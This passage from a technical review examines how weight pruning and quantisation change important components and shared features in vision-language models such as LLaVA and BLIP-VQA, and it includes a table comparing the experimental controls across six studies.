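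Elluru and colleagues also compared the 25 most important components in their models before and after deleting half the weights outside the language model. They identified these components by patching activations between runs on original and changed images from Visual CounterFact. The overlap (shared components divided by all components in either list) was 0.76 in LLaVA and 0.72 in BLIP-VQA, an older model.

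The information in these components changed more than the list suggests. Elluru and colleagues trained an auxiliary network on the activations of the full and pruned models together. It describes both sets of activations as combinations of features, and each shared feature has a direction in each model. In LLaVA, the full and pruned models shared 92% of the features, but the average cosine similarity between a shared feature's two directions was only 0.47, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In BLIP-VQA, they shared 98%, with an average similarity of 0.10. Many features also became weaker after pruning.

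After pruning, a list of important components can look almost intact even though their outputs have changed in ways that the unpruned language model never learned to handle. In LLaVA, quantisation, which stores weights with less precision, changed the ranking of the top components more than pruning did (a rank correlation of 0.47 with the original, compared with 0.76) but kept the shared features better aligned (0.73, compared with 0.47). It also lowered GQA accuracy by only 2.3 points, compared with 6.6 for pruning.

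Accuracy fell by 5.4 to 7.7 points across three benchmarks in these experiments, so they don't show a stable score hiding damage. The features also came from the encoder's summary vector, whereas LLaVA passes patch vectors to the language model. Freezing a circuit's weights avoids direct damage to the surviving heads, but their inputs can still change because fixed mean values replace some of the earlier computation.

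### Controls in these studies

The next table lists the controls in the main experiments of six of these studies. For Ma and colleagues, it covers only the adversarial POPE test.

| Study | Blind run | Changed images | Other ways of pruning or compressing | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endo and colleagues | yes | no | evenly spaced tokens | no |
| Liao and colleagues | no | no | shrunken images | no |
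| Ma and colleagues | no | no | their own token selection | no |
| *MWOP* | no | no | random masks | yes |
| Elluru and colleagues | no | only to find components | quantisation | no |
| Huang and colleagues | yes, at each size | no | removal of whole layers | tested before and after |

Token pruning requires only one blind run, because a model with no image tokens has none to prune. A model with pruned weights or attention paths needs its own blind run. Of the three studies that pruned these, only the one by Huang and colleagues included such a run.

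None of the six studies tested whether the pruned model answered the same question correctly for two different images. Elluru and colleagues already had suitable image pairs in Visual CounterFact. If their pruned LLaVA named the right colour for both images in most pairs, it would still be reading colour from the image, despite the rotated features. If it gave the object's usual colour both times, it would have lost that ability or stopped using it, and a test on ordinary photographs might not show this.
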